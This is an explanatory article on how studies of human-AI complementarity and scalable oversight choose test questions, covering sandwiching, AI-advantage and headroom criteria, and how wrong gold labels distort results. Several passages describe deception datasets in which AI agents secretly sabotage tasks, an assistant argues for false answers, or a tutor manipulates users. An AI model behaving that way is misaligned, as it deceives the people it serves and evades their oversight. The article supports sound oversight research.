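# Choosing test questions that AI answers better than lay people: criteria, risks and what the results can show

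## Why a study would want questions that AI answers better than lay people

Researchers who study teamwork between people and AI usually give both the same questions, mark the answers against a key, and check whether some way of combining the two does better than either alone. What they can find depends largely on the questions they choose. Several teams have chosen questions that AI models answer better than lay people, mostly because they expect people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. These teams also want answers they can check and tasks that resemble real work, and it is hard to find questions that meet all three criteria.

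### One question, from selection to score

In a hypothetical study, a research team needs medical questions and finds one in a bank of practice questions for pharmacists: "If a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin starts a course of the antibiotic metronidazole, does the risk of bleeding rise, fall or stay the same?" The answer key lists "rise", because the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin. The team adopts this as the *gold label*, the answer against which it will score both people and models. The question and the answer that counts as correct together form an *item*.

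The team then shows the question, without the key, to three *lay people*, meaning people without expertise in the item's subject. In most of these studies, these are paid participants recruited through a website such as Prolific. One picks "rise" and two pick "stay the same", so individual accuracy on the item is one in three. The team may also score the most common answer among the three, called the *committee answer*, which here is "stay the same" and scores zero. Separately, the team puts the question to an AI model, often many times. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) drew 20 responses per item from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and kept the most common one. If the model's answer is "rise", it gets the point.

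The *AI advantage* is the AI's accuracy minus the people's, in percentage points. It depends on whether people are scored individually or by majority vote. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 Prolific participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The study used 1,918 sentences that more careful raters had already labelled. An AI fact-checker with a search engine got 87.7% right. Individual participants averaged 75.1%, which makes the AI advantage 12.6 points, but their majority votes reached 80.6%, which reduces it to 7.1 points.

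Average scores don't show which items each side got right. The AI answered the warfarin item correctly and the committee did not. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of such items the *risk* (R), because choosing the human answer on them would discard a correct AI answer. They call the share that people answer correctly and the AI answers wrongly the *opportunity* (Ω).

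*Complementarity* means that a human-AI combination scores higher than the better of the two alone. If lay people get 60% and the AI gets 70%, a combination at 74% shows complementarity and a combination at 68% does not, however much the people gained. Researchers try to reach it in two main ways:

- *Hybridisation*: they collect human and AI answers separately and choose one of them for each item. For example, they keep the model's answer on warfarin if its confidence is high and take the committee's answer if it is low.
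- *Assistance*: they show people AI output before the people give their own answer. For example, the three participants read the model's paragraph on how the antibiotic affects warfarin, and then choose.

Jain and colleagues achieved complementarity through hybridisation even though their AI was more accurate than the humans. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote on those sentences and the AI on the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. They chose the 0.62 cut-off because it gave close to the best results on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. Assistance has a separate risk of *over-reliance*, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong.

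### Supervising a system that knows more than you do

Developers train AI models partly on human judgement. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards whatever they rated highly. If the raters can't tell good outputs from bad ones, training rewards outputs that merely look good. The problem of supervising models that outperform their supervisors is called *scalable oversight*. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean supervising a larger number of outputs.

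It is hard to study how well people supervise an AI that answers questions better than everyone, because nobody can check whether the supervisors reached the right verdict. Researchers can avoid this problem by having lay people supervise the AI on questions that experts have already answered. The model can answer a question about metronidazole better than a participant who has never heard of the drug, but researchers with the pharmacists' answer key can still see when the participant wrongly trusts the model.

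Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the case for this kind of research in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra's main example was health advice. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on so much medical text that it could plausibly give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default it didn't, because it continued a prompt the way a random internet user might. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model contained could get its best advice and know that they had. Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform some group of people at a particular task, and saw supervising such a model as a small version of the long-run problem.

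To be interesting in this sense, a task needed more than an AI advantage. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as advice, summaries or stories, for which no simple rule computes a score. Go did not qualify because AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play it better than any human from wins and losses alone, without human supervision.

Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, in which researchers pick a task where the model's ability lies between that of a less capable group of people and a more capable one, then find a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgements. One suggested project began by training a model to write short computer programs with feedback from expert engineers. The researchers would then try to match that performance using a process that people who cannot code could carry out. Other suggested projects applied the same approach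 to questions in economics or physics, and to translation supervised by people who speak only one of the two languages. In the comments under the essay, Cotra agreed with a reader that the second stage should completely exclude the experts and any data from them. Otherwise the lay people would be relying on expert knowledge, when the experiment is meant to simulate its absence.

Another criticism in those comments was that the sandwich problem is centuries old. When a business owner who knows no law hires a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, the contract is usually worse than one written by an owner who knows law. If people haven't solved this among themselves, experiments with language models may not solve it either. Cotra granted that it might be hard to solve without new ideas, and hoped that the attempts would produce some. Sandwiching experiments also can't test what happens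 once a model beats every expert, because they need experts who are better than the model. In the appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra guessed by extrapolation that techniques that had worked across many subjects and levels of human ability would probably keep working on models slightly better than the best humans.

### The first sandwiching experiment

The following year Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried the idea out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In the full design they describe, lay people try to make a model perform a task reliably, using any tools they like except help from experts, and stop once they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts examine the result only after that. In the simpler experiment they ran, participants could chat with the model but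 not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. These changes made the work much cheaper but moved it away from Cotra's fuzzy tasks, since multiple-choice questions have definite answers.

Bowman and colleagues chose two tasks that put people at a disadvantage in different ways. MMLU is a benchmark (a fixed set of items for scoring models) of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. Many of them need specialised knowledge that most people lack. Bowman and colleagues expected the model to have the facts but to be poor at combining them, which would leave the people something to contribute. QuALITY has questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. Any fluent adult can answer them after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, so the team allowed only five minutes, and participants had to rely on the model to find the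 relevant passages. A reader of Cotra's essay had suggested this approach of giving people too little time for a task they could otherwise do.

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Each participant answered 100 questions with its help and another 100 without.

| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | QuALITY with time limit, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lay person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
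| Lay people alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Lay person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Lay people with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (MMLU) or readers without a time limit (QuALITY), earlier estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Individuals who could consult the model beat its best score by about ten points on both tasks, which is complementarity by a wide margin. On MMLU, though, the model did no better than the average participant when asked directly. It led by 8.4 points only when prompted to write out 20 separate lines of reasoning, from which a second model picked the best, and even then it only matched the participants' combined vote. On QuALITY, where the time limit held people back, it led the average participant by 18.3 points.

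The numbers come from four people per task. Each group originally had a fifth, who did far better alone than the rest (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because someone who outperforms the model does not lack what it can supply. This follows from the design, but they acknowledge that it makes it harder to see cases where the model's assistance does not help. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, feedback that nobody supervising a stronger system would have. Even when the assisted participants' combined vote on MMLU reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

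These results come from 2022 models, and later work has made them look less general. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the data and found that on MMLU, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to reach the right answer. They suspect that part of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. The evidence is suggestive at best, because long conversations may just be a sign of hard questions, and QuALITY showed no such pattern. But if they are right, some of the gain came from participants knowing things the model did not, and there are fewer such things as models improve.

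In a similar experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, chosen so that participants would know little beforehand. The 192 participants answered 55% correctly at first, just above the 50% expected from guessing, and 71% after talking to a model. The model alone answered 75% correctly, so although talking to it helped participants a good deal, they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

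### Three purposes that need different items

People build question sets for at least three reasons, and an item that suits one can be useless for another.

Ranking AI models requires questions on which the models differ, regardless of how lay people do. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, works well for this. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini got 19.3% of a sample right, which leaves a stronger model plenty of *headroom*, the distance between a score and a perfect one. The same questions are of little use in a study of human-AI combinations. Committees of lay people got 12.5% right, so on at least two thirds of the questions neither the committees nor the model had a correct answer to contribute.

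A test of oversight needs an AI that answers better than its supervisors but is still wrong fairly often. On the warfarin item, where the model is right, a participant who copies it gets full marks, and the researchers cannot tell whether that person would have caught a mistake. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, dealt with this by having AI argue for the false answer as well as the true one. They wrote statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few lay people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate them. The share of human judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side, which was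 equally likely to be true or false.

The reason the AI does better can matter as much as the size of its lead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weak language models as stand-ins for human judges. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, judges did better with a debate than by answering directly. On tasks where both had the same access, such as mathematics and coding, the results were mixed. So an oversight method that works when people lack reading time, as on QuALITY, may not work when they lack knowledge, as on MMLU. Studies also differ in what they compare lay supervision with. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people without a software background who direct a model as it writes product requirements, and compares their results with those under expert supervision. Recchia and colleagues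 also want to know whether supervisors do better than they would by simply deferring to the model.

A study can measure complementarity only if the people and the AI both make mistakes, and on different items. If every question were like the warfarin one, with the AI right and the people wrong, even an *oracle* could do no better than the AI alone. An oracle is an imaginary selector that picks the correct answer whenever either side has given it. Shi and colleagues therefore looked for tasks to which both could contribute, and kept only those on which a model scored below 70% in screening. Their committees scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%. The people were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of items, so an oracle would have scored 78.0%.

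Complementarity does not require the AI to be ahead, but Xu and colleagues made a substantial lead over lay people one of their four criteria for choosing datasets. In the result, committees scored 49.9% and the AI scored 68.9%. Both teams were measuring complementarity, and both cited the oversight of stronger AI systems as their reason. To imitate that future, a study would want a wide gap between people and AI, although a narrow gap gives the two a better chance of improving on each other.

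## How two benchmarks of 2026 chose their questions

Xu and colleagues built their question set almost entirely from existing benchmarks. They had four criteria for choosing them:

- broad task diversity
- verifiable answers
- realistic data
- evidence that AI substantially outperforms lay people on a large portion of the items

The last of these requires an AI advantage. Xu and colleagues gave no numerical threshold for "substantially" or "a large portion", so their reviewers had to judge whether a dataset qualified.

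### From review to 1,886 items

Each candidate dataset went through three rounds of review. First, one team member assessed it alone. Another then checked that assessment against the criteria and recorded basic facts, such as the dataset's size, answer format, difficulty for people, and human and AI scores. In the last round, the team checked whether the gold labels were reliable, confirmed that human accuracy was below expert level, and recorded why the dataset should be included. Reviewers also noted practical problems, such as questions that would burden lay participants or mathematical notation that would be hard to show in the survey.

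All of this concerned whole datasets. The team sampled individual questions uniformly within each source, so every eligible question had the same chance of selection whether or not the AI did better on it. The eligibility filters were mostly practical. The team removed items with images, complicated tables or heavy formatting, and multiple-choice items with an unusual number of options. It also limited QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used, to questions marked as difficult.

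Xu and colleagues selected three sources on deception separately. They obtained private transcripts from the creators of tests in which an AI assistant sometimes deceives or sabotages its user, and asked participants whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. As with the other sources, they wanted clear answers and realistic uses. To leave room for improvement, they also wanted people alone and AI alone to each score below about 85%, a criterion that was not on the main list. They did not list an AI advantage among their priorities for these sources. About two thirds of the transcripts count as deceptive, which mostly means that the deception succeeded.

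SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, was one of the original sources, but it left little room for improvement because accuracy on it was over 98% in preliminary results. Xu and colleagues therefore added FACTS Search, whose questions often require looking up several facts and combining them. They kept SimpleQA in the published total of 1,886 items but left it out of the hybridisation experiments. The AI was 17 points ahead of the committees on SimpleQA, which easily met the requirement for an AI advantage, but the AI got only 3 of the 180 scored questions wrong, so people had almost nothing to correct.

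Xu and colleagues chose the size of the set by simulation. Using effect sizes from Jain and colleagues, whose hybrid had beaten the AI by 1.6 points, they estimated that they would need 1,500 items for a 90% chance of detecting such a gain. (To detect the difference between people and AI, 250 would be enough.) Without SimpleQA they had 1,586 items, but they used 40% of those to calibrate confidence scores and set thresholds, which left 952 to score. The gain was also only 0.4 points, and they estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. In Jain and colleagues' study the AI had led the committees by 7 points, while Xu and colleagues had looked for questions on which it led by a lot.

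### How far ahead the AI was

The scores below are for the items that Xu and colleagues set aside for testing. The human score is for the committee answer, and the AI score is for GPT-5-mini.

| Source | Task | Items (scored) | Committee, % | AI, % | AI advantage, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | Logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks | 387 (232) | 29.7 | 61.6 | 32 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 146 (88) | 44.3 | 68.2 | 24 |
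| QuALITY, hard subset | Questions about long stories | 300 (180) | 61.1 | 80.6 | 19 |
| FACTS Search | Facts that require web searches | 300 (180) | 69.4 | 86.7 | 17 |
| SHADE-Arena | Is an AI agent sabotaging its task? | 106 (64) | 42.2 | 57.8 | 16 |
| Web of Lies | Is an assistant arguing for a false answer? | 100 (60) | 73.3 | 81.7 | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 147 (88) | 12.5 | 19.3 | 7 |
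| Hidden Agenda | Is an AI tutor manipulating the user? | 100 (60) | 83.3 | 81.7 | −2 |
| All of the above | | 1,586 (952) | 49.9 | 68.9 | 19 |
| SimpleQA Verified (left out) | Short factual questions | 300 (180) | 81.7 | 98.3 | 17 |

The claim that "AI substantially outperforms lay people" is accurate for the whole set but not for every source. On Hidden Agenda, the committees beat the AI by one item out of 60, though individual participants (77.8%) scored lower than the AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, the AI led by six items out of 88, and both sides got more than four fifths of the questions wrong. On SHADE-Arena, the AI led by 16 points, but anyone who answered "yes, suspicious" every time would have got about two thirds of the transcripts right, more than either the committees or the AI did.

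The criterion applies to individual items, though, and an average lead doesn't show how many of them the AI was ahead on. Xu and colleagues report that the AI was right and the committee wrong on 27.9% of the items, and that the reverse was true on 8.9%. The difference is the 19-point lead. On the remaining 63% neither side was ahead, because both were right (41.0%) or both were wrong (22.2%).

The AI outperformed the committee on a little more than a quarter of the items. The share varies by source, from 10% on Hidden Agenda to 39% on BIG-Bench. Without a stated threshold, it is unclear whether a quarter counts as "a large portion". This way of counting is also rather coarse. If two of three participants answer an item correctly and the AI answers it correctly 20 times out of 20, the item counts as a draw, although the AI was more reliable. When scored individually, participants averaged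 43.5%, 25 points below the AI.

This happened because Xu and colleagues applied the criterion to whole datasets and then sampled questions from them uniformly. A dataset where the AI leads by 20 points on average still contains many questions that everyone gets right and many that everyone gets wrong, and a uniform sample keeps them in proportion. Xu and colleagues could have kept only the questions on which the AI was ahead, but then their scores would not have described the datasets the questions came from.

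The overall lead also depends on how many items each source contributed. BIG-Bench supplied 24% of the scored items and 41% of the AI's surplus of correct answers. The lead would have been 15 points without BIG-Bench, and also 15 if all eight sources had counted equally. This source is probably BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a harder collection, rather than BIG-Bench itself. Xu and colleagues label it "bbeh" in their results by dataset, and Shi and colleagues describe the items as BBEH Mini.

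The committees' 44.3% on GPQA Diamond is probably a bit too high, and the AI's lead correspondingly too small, because the correct answer was always "Option 1". The source file lists the correct answer first, and the team did not shuffle the options. Participants picked the first option 38.2% of the time on these questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions, though some of that difference may come from people knowing the answer.

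### More than forty candidates, eight datasets

Shi and colleagues, who included several members of the earlier team, also started from existing benchmarks, but they wanted questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI. They reviewed more than forty candidates, on subjects from the monitoring of AI agents to truthfulness, against five criteria:

- *Safety relevance*: the task reflects an oversight activity, such as auditing a model, monitoring it or judging its answers for training.
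- *Reliable labels*: at least 90% of the gold labels are correct, and they come from experts or a curated answer key.
- *Model headroom*: an AI model scores below 70% in screening.
- *Realism*: the task reflects how people use AI now or will in the near future.
- *Availability*: the licence permits the team to use the data and, where possible, to pass it on.

The team first read each candidate dataset and rejected the unsuitable ones. They then ran a screening model on 100 to 200 random items from each of the rest, before spending anything on human participants. The most common reason for rejection was that the model already scored close to 100%. Other candidates were rejected because their gold labels came from a language model and nobody had checked them against human judgement, or because the team could not obtain the data. The team built one of the eight final datasets, Diff-Aware, from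 legislation and medical sources.

The scores below cover the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, so the totals differ slightly from those for the full set. The two models are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Dataset | Task | Items | Committee, % | Sonnet, % | Gemini, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Mark four answers to a question about a culture as true or false | 1,227 | 71 | 73 | 67 |
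| Attune | Pick the AI reply that the original user preferred | 800 | 46 | 53 | 49 |
| SafeAgentBench | Should a household robot carry out this task or refuse? | 640 | 85 | 78 | 84 |
| Liar's Bench | Is the AI's final message deceptive? | 464 | 47 | 47 | 43 |
| BBEH-Safety | Five task types from BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 300 | 40 | 49 | 47 |
| FACTS Search | Facts that require web searches | 300 | 80 | 81 | 89 |
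| Diff-Aware | When is it right to treat groups of people differently? | 120 | 38 | 84 | 72 |
| SHADE-Arena | Is an AI agent sabotaging its task? | 106 | 61 | 69 | 72 |
| All | | 3,957 | 65 | 67 | 65 |

The 3,957 items are somewhat less varied than their number suggests. CulturalBench alone accounts for 31% of them, and the 800 Attune items come from only 172 families of related conversations.

These datasets meet the headroom criterion only loosely, much as the earlier ones only loosely met the requirement of an AI advantage. On five of the eight, at least one of the two models scored above the 70% limit, and Gemini reached 89% on FACTS Search. Chance variation in a sample of 100 or 200 items cannot explain a gap that wide. More likely, the screening model, which Shi and colleagues do not name, was weaker or had no access to a search engine. Sonnet and Gemini did have search when they answered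 the FACTS questions, and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 8% on them. Xu and colleagues had already measured 86.7% on FACTS Search with GPT-5-mini. A 70% limit is therefore meaningful only for a particular model with particular tools.

### Three separate answers to every item

Shi and colleagues also required that, for every item, an answer from people, an answer from a model and a gold label could each be obtained independently of the other two. They applied this requirement regardless of a dataset's other merits.

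If any of the three is missing, nobody can tell whether the item counts towards the opportunity, the risk or neither. For example, people and models can both write a kind reply to a worried patient, but there is no answer key for judging which replies are correct. Automatic tests could check a model's attempt at a complex computer program, but most lay people would have nothing to submit.

The gold label should be independent of the answers being tested, because an answer that helps to determine the label is more likely to match it. If a model wrote the labels, another model with the same blind spots would score well by repeating its mistakes. The same applies to people. Attune is a borderline case because its gold label is a human opinion, namely which of two replies the participant in the original conversation preferred. Its items still qualify because the test is given to other people,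 who have to work out which reply the participant preferred.

The three answers also have to be in the same format. On CulturalBench, participants had to write "true" or "false" for each of four options, and the team's software accepted only one way of writing this. It silently discarded 25.8% of the ratings from people working without assistance, but almost none from people using one of the AI-assisted interfaces, because that interface restricted what they could type. Most of the apparent benefit of that kind of assistance on CulturalBench came from this error. Shi and colleagues found it and recovered the lost ratings by making the software accept other formats.

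### From an AI advantage to room for improvement

Both teams wanted verifiable answers and realistic tasks, although Shi and colleagues defined these more precisely. Xu and colleagues also wanted diversity, whereas Shi and colleagues wanted relevance to safety. They differed most in what they required of the scores. None of the five criteria requires the AI to do better than lay people, and the headroom criterion doesn't mention people.

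The two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same bank of pharmacists' questions. If the AI gets 90% of them right and lay people get 40%, the bank has the AI advantage that Xu and colleagues were looking for, but Shi and colleagues would reject it. If both get 50%, Shi and colleagues would accept the bank and Xu and colleagues would reject it. The two rules can also agree, for instance when the AI scores 65% and lay people 40%.

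The new rule sets a minimum number of AI mistakes. A model that scores below 70% is wrong on more than 30% of the items, and those are the only items on which a person can correct it. But the rule doesn't guarantee that people will be right on any of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the committees were right and the AI wrong on only 5.7% of the questions.

Shi and colleagues came up with this change before seeing their results. Rishub Jain, the first author of the 2025 study, led both projects. In *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm*, a funding request written while the second project was under way, Jain planned a dataset on which people and AI would both score below 70%. The published list of criteria doesn't include the limit on people's scores. Shi and colleagues refer to a "two-sided headroom criterion" in an appendix, but they give no upper limit for people there either. Committees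 scored 85% on SafeAgentBench.

The new criteria probably explain only part of the drop in the AI's lead over the committees, from 19 points to about 3. The lead also shrank on sources that both teams used, from 17 points to 1 with Sonnet and 9 with Gemini on FACTS Search, and from 16 to 8 with Sonnet and 11 with Gemini on SHADE-Arena. The models, the participants and their instructions had all changed between the studies, and the committees did much better on both sources in the later one.

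The mix of items also affects the comparison. When all datasets count equally, the AI's lead in Xu and colleagues' set falls from 19 points to 15, and Sonnet's lead in Shi and colleagues' test items rises from about 2 points to about 8. Much of that rise comes from Diff-Aware, where Sonnet was 47 points ahead on only 58 items. The two question sets still differ in the direction one would expect from their criteria, but by much less than in the headline figures.

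### Two datasets withdrawn after admission

Shi and colleagues admitted ten datasets and later withdrew two. They dropped SafeAgentBench-Abstracted because it overlapped heavily with SafeAgentBench. They dropped BBEH Mini because it tests a model's abilities rather than recording how people use AI, and because its tasks were so complicated that they delayed the human ratings. BBEH Mini appears to be the same source that supplied the largest share of Xu and colleagues' items and the widest AI lead. Some of this material remains in BBEH-Safety, which keeps five task types from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, including truth-teller puzzles and a cartoon caption contest.

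Shi and colleagues disclose both withdrawals because, they write, removing datasets afterwards is "exactly the manoeuvre that makes complementarity results unreproducible". The figures from Xu and colleagues show how much a removal can change the results. In their set, people were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items. If they had kept only the three deception sources, that share would have been 15.2% and the AI's lead would have fallen from 19 points to 8, without any answer changing. Their exclusion of SimpleQA, which they also disclose, had a smaller effect in the same direction, since the share would have been at most 7.8% with SimpleQA included.

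A team that has already seen some of its scores could make such a choice without intending to mislead, because there is nearly always a respectable reason to drop a dataset. The delays with BBEH Mini came to light only after people had started rating it. Shi and colleagues give reasons unrelated to scores, but they do not report how people and AI had done on the withdrawn items, so readers cannot work out how the two removals affected the totals.

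## Verifiable answers and the effect of wrong labels

Xu and colleagues asked for verifiable answers when they chose their datasets, and Shi and colleagues asked for reliable labels. "Verifiable" can refer to at least three different properties of an item:

- *Labelled*: the item has a gold label, so researchers can score answers to it.
- *Confirmable*: an expert or a program can establish that the gold label is correct.
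- *Checkable*: a participant can find out during the task whether an answer is correct.

### Items that researchers can score and participants cannot check

The warfarin question is labelled, because the question bank lists an answer, and confirmable, because a pharmacist can say whether that answer is right. It is checkable if the study lets participants use a web browser, since they can then look up both drugs in a minute or two. Without a browser, they can only guess or trust the model.

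Studies differ on whether participants may use outside help. Jain and colleagues let participants research every sentence online. Xu and colleagues allowed the internet and other AI tools, as long as participants did not rely on AI alone. Shi and colleagues prohibited outside help on SafeAgentBench, the household-robot dataset.

Researchers can also remove participants' means of checking. Bowman and colleagues did this by limiting reading time. Xu and colleagues removed the AI's written reasoning and its instructions for the hidden task from their deception transcripts, because they found that the reasoning made deception too easy to spot. The researchers knew the AI's instructions, but participants had to infer them from its behaviour.

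An oversight study may want items like these, which are labelled but not checkable, because people who supervise an AI that knows more than they do can't look up the right answer. If participants can look it up, the study partly measures how well they search. But participants who can check nothing can only decide how far to trust the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which the AI supplies evidence, tests or small subtasks that people can assess even if they couldn't have answered the question.

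Some items have labels that only the person who gave them can confirm. In one item from Attune, a user asks whether music can have bad effects on hormones, and participants choose between two nearly identical AI replies. One ends with a question about a film the user had watched. The person in the original conversation and all three unassisted participants preferred that reply, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the other. In a rationale written to assist participants, Sonnet described the film question as out of place "without prior context". Shi and colleagues had left out the earlier conversation, so neither the models nor the participants could check whether the film had come up. The item counts as one on which people can correct the AI, but its label records only one person's preference.

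Requiring a gold label also rules out some of the tasks that motivate these studies. Xu and colleagues mention detecting subtle deception, judging whether an AI's behaviour fits human values, and predicting the long-term consequences of its actions. Such tasks often have no clear answer to score against.

### Where gold labels come from

The easiest way to get verifiable answers is to use an existing answer key, such as the one for an exam, but keys can contain mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, and none in the keys to the other two exams it checked.

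Expert agreement takes more work to establish. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science set that Xu and colleagues used, contains only questions for which two other experts independently reached the question writer's answer.

Jain and colleagues had three people trained in fact-checking judge each sentence, and used the majority verdict as the gold label. The labels are therefore also a committee's answers, though this committee was better trained than the one they are used to score. The team discarded any sentence that one of the three thought did not need assessing. They reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them "very accurate", but they give no error rate.

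Programs can check some answers automatically, for example by running code and comparing its output with the expected one. These programs can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites research in which weak tests accepted faulty code, other research in which checkers often rejected correct work, and an audit that found flawed checks in seven out of ten benchmarks for AI agents. A program can mark a correct answer wrong even when the gold label is right. On one physics problem about the tension in a rope, the label was √6P/18 and a model answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model zero.

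Researchers can also create labels by planting errors. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested an AI critic on computer programs in which people had planted bugs, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. The critic did better than individual people. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, people working with the critic did not do better than the critic alone. A program with a planted bug has at least one known fault, but it may have others that nobody planted.

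Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted a curve for the probability that a model's answer matches the gold label:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's general ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The floor c roughly represents lucky guesses, and the ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the label. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better, which means that stronger models were less likely to match the label. This happened on 874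 items, and some ways of making labels led to many more flags than others:

| How the label was made | Set of items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers to school mathematics problems | GSM8K, multiple-choice version | 5 of 1,296 (<1%) |
| Expert author, confirmed by two other experts | GPQA Diamond | 6 of 165 (4%) |
| Agreement between two AI judges | RewardBench 2, factuality | 37 of 380 (10%) |
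| Automatic tests of computer code | RM-Bench, hard code | 69 of 576 (12%) |
| Answer key copied from an earlier benchmark | JudgeBench, knowledge | 14 of 97 (14%) |
| Program that checks whether a reply follows instructions | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 23 of 112 (21%) |
| Factual errors inserted into one of two replies | RM-Bench, hard chat | 112 of 349 (32%) |

The inserted errors did so badly mostly because of how RM-Bench pairs replies. Its hard version pairs a very short "better" reply with a detailed one that contains the inserted error, and the detailed reply can be more useful despite the error.

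A flagged item may still have a correct label. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, but as a strong model it may share the mistakes of the models whose answers produced the flags. A correctly labelled item can also be flagged because weak models guess while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. If lay people get such an item right, it is exactly the kind of item a study of complementarity is meant to find, but researchers cannot tell it from a mislabelled one using the models' answers alone.

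### Labels that record whether deception worked

The labels in Xu and colleagues' three deception sources come from what happened in earlier experiments. In Web of Lies, a conversation counted as deceptive if the original participant had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after talking to a dishonest assistant, or had lost more than 20 percent of their confidence in the correct answer. In Hidden Agenda, it counted if the participant had done what the assistant secretly wanted. SHADE-Arena has no participant to mislead, and a transcript counted as deceptive if the AI agent had completed its hidden side task.

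In every deceptive conversation in Web of Lies and Hidden Agenda, therefore, a person failed to resist the deception. The set leaves out conversations in which the original participant saw through the assistant, which would probably have been easier for new participants too. Leaving them out probably lowers lay people's scores. It may also lower the AI's, but there is less reason to expect that, because nobody chose the conversations based on whether an AI was deceived. Some of the AI advantage on Web of Lies could come from this selection. The new participants did have the advantage of being told in the question to look for suspicious behaviour.

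SHADE-Arena's 35 non-deceptive transcripts are those in which the agent completed its main task but not the side task. This rule creates a different problem, because it does not separate agents that never attempted the side task from agents that attempted it and failed. A lay person or AI that noticed a failed attempt and called it suspicious would have been right about the behaviour but marked wrong. It is therefore hard to judge either side's ability to detect sabotage from the low scores on this source.

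### How wrong labels create false opportunities

The opportunity Ω is the share of items that people answer correctly and the AI answers wrongly, and the risk R is the share for which the reverse is true. Wrong labels move some items from Ω to R and others from R to Ω.

Suppose that every item has two options and that a share ε of the gold labels is wrong, at random. If the AI is right and the committee wrong on an item with a wrong label, the committee gets the point, and the item looks like one on which people corrected the AI. If both gave the same answer, they gain or lose the point together, and the item adds nothing to the opportunity. So the apparent opportunity is made up of the real opportunities with correct labels and the risks with wrong ones:

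apparent Ω = (1 − ε)Ω + εR

In a set with Ω = 3%, R = 27% and ε = 10%, the correct labels preserve nine tenths of the real opportunity, or 2.7%, and the wrong labels add a tenth of the risk, which is also 2.7%. The apparent opportunity is therefore 5.4%, but the AI was right on half of those items. An oracle would seem to gain 5.4 points over the AI, although the true gain is 3. A method that learned to pick the human answer on the items where the AI was right would replace correct answers with wrong ones while its measured score went up.

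A large AI advantage makes this worse because it means there are more items that only the AI gets right, and a wrong label on any of them creates a false opportunity. The table shows what share of the apparent opportunity is false when the real opportunity is 3%:

| Risk (R) | AI advantage, points | 1% of labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 13% | 10 | 4% | 19% | 33% |
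| 27% | 24 | 8% | 32% | 50% |

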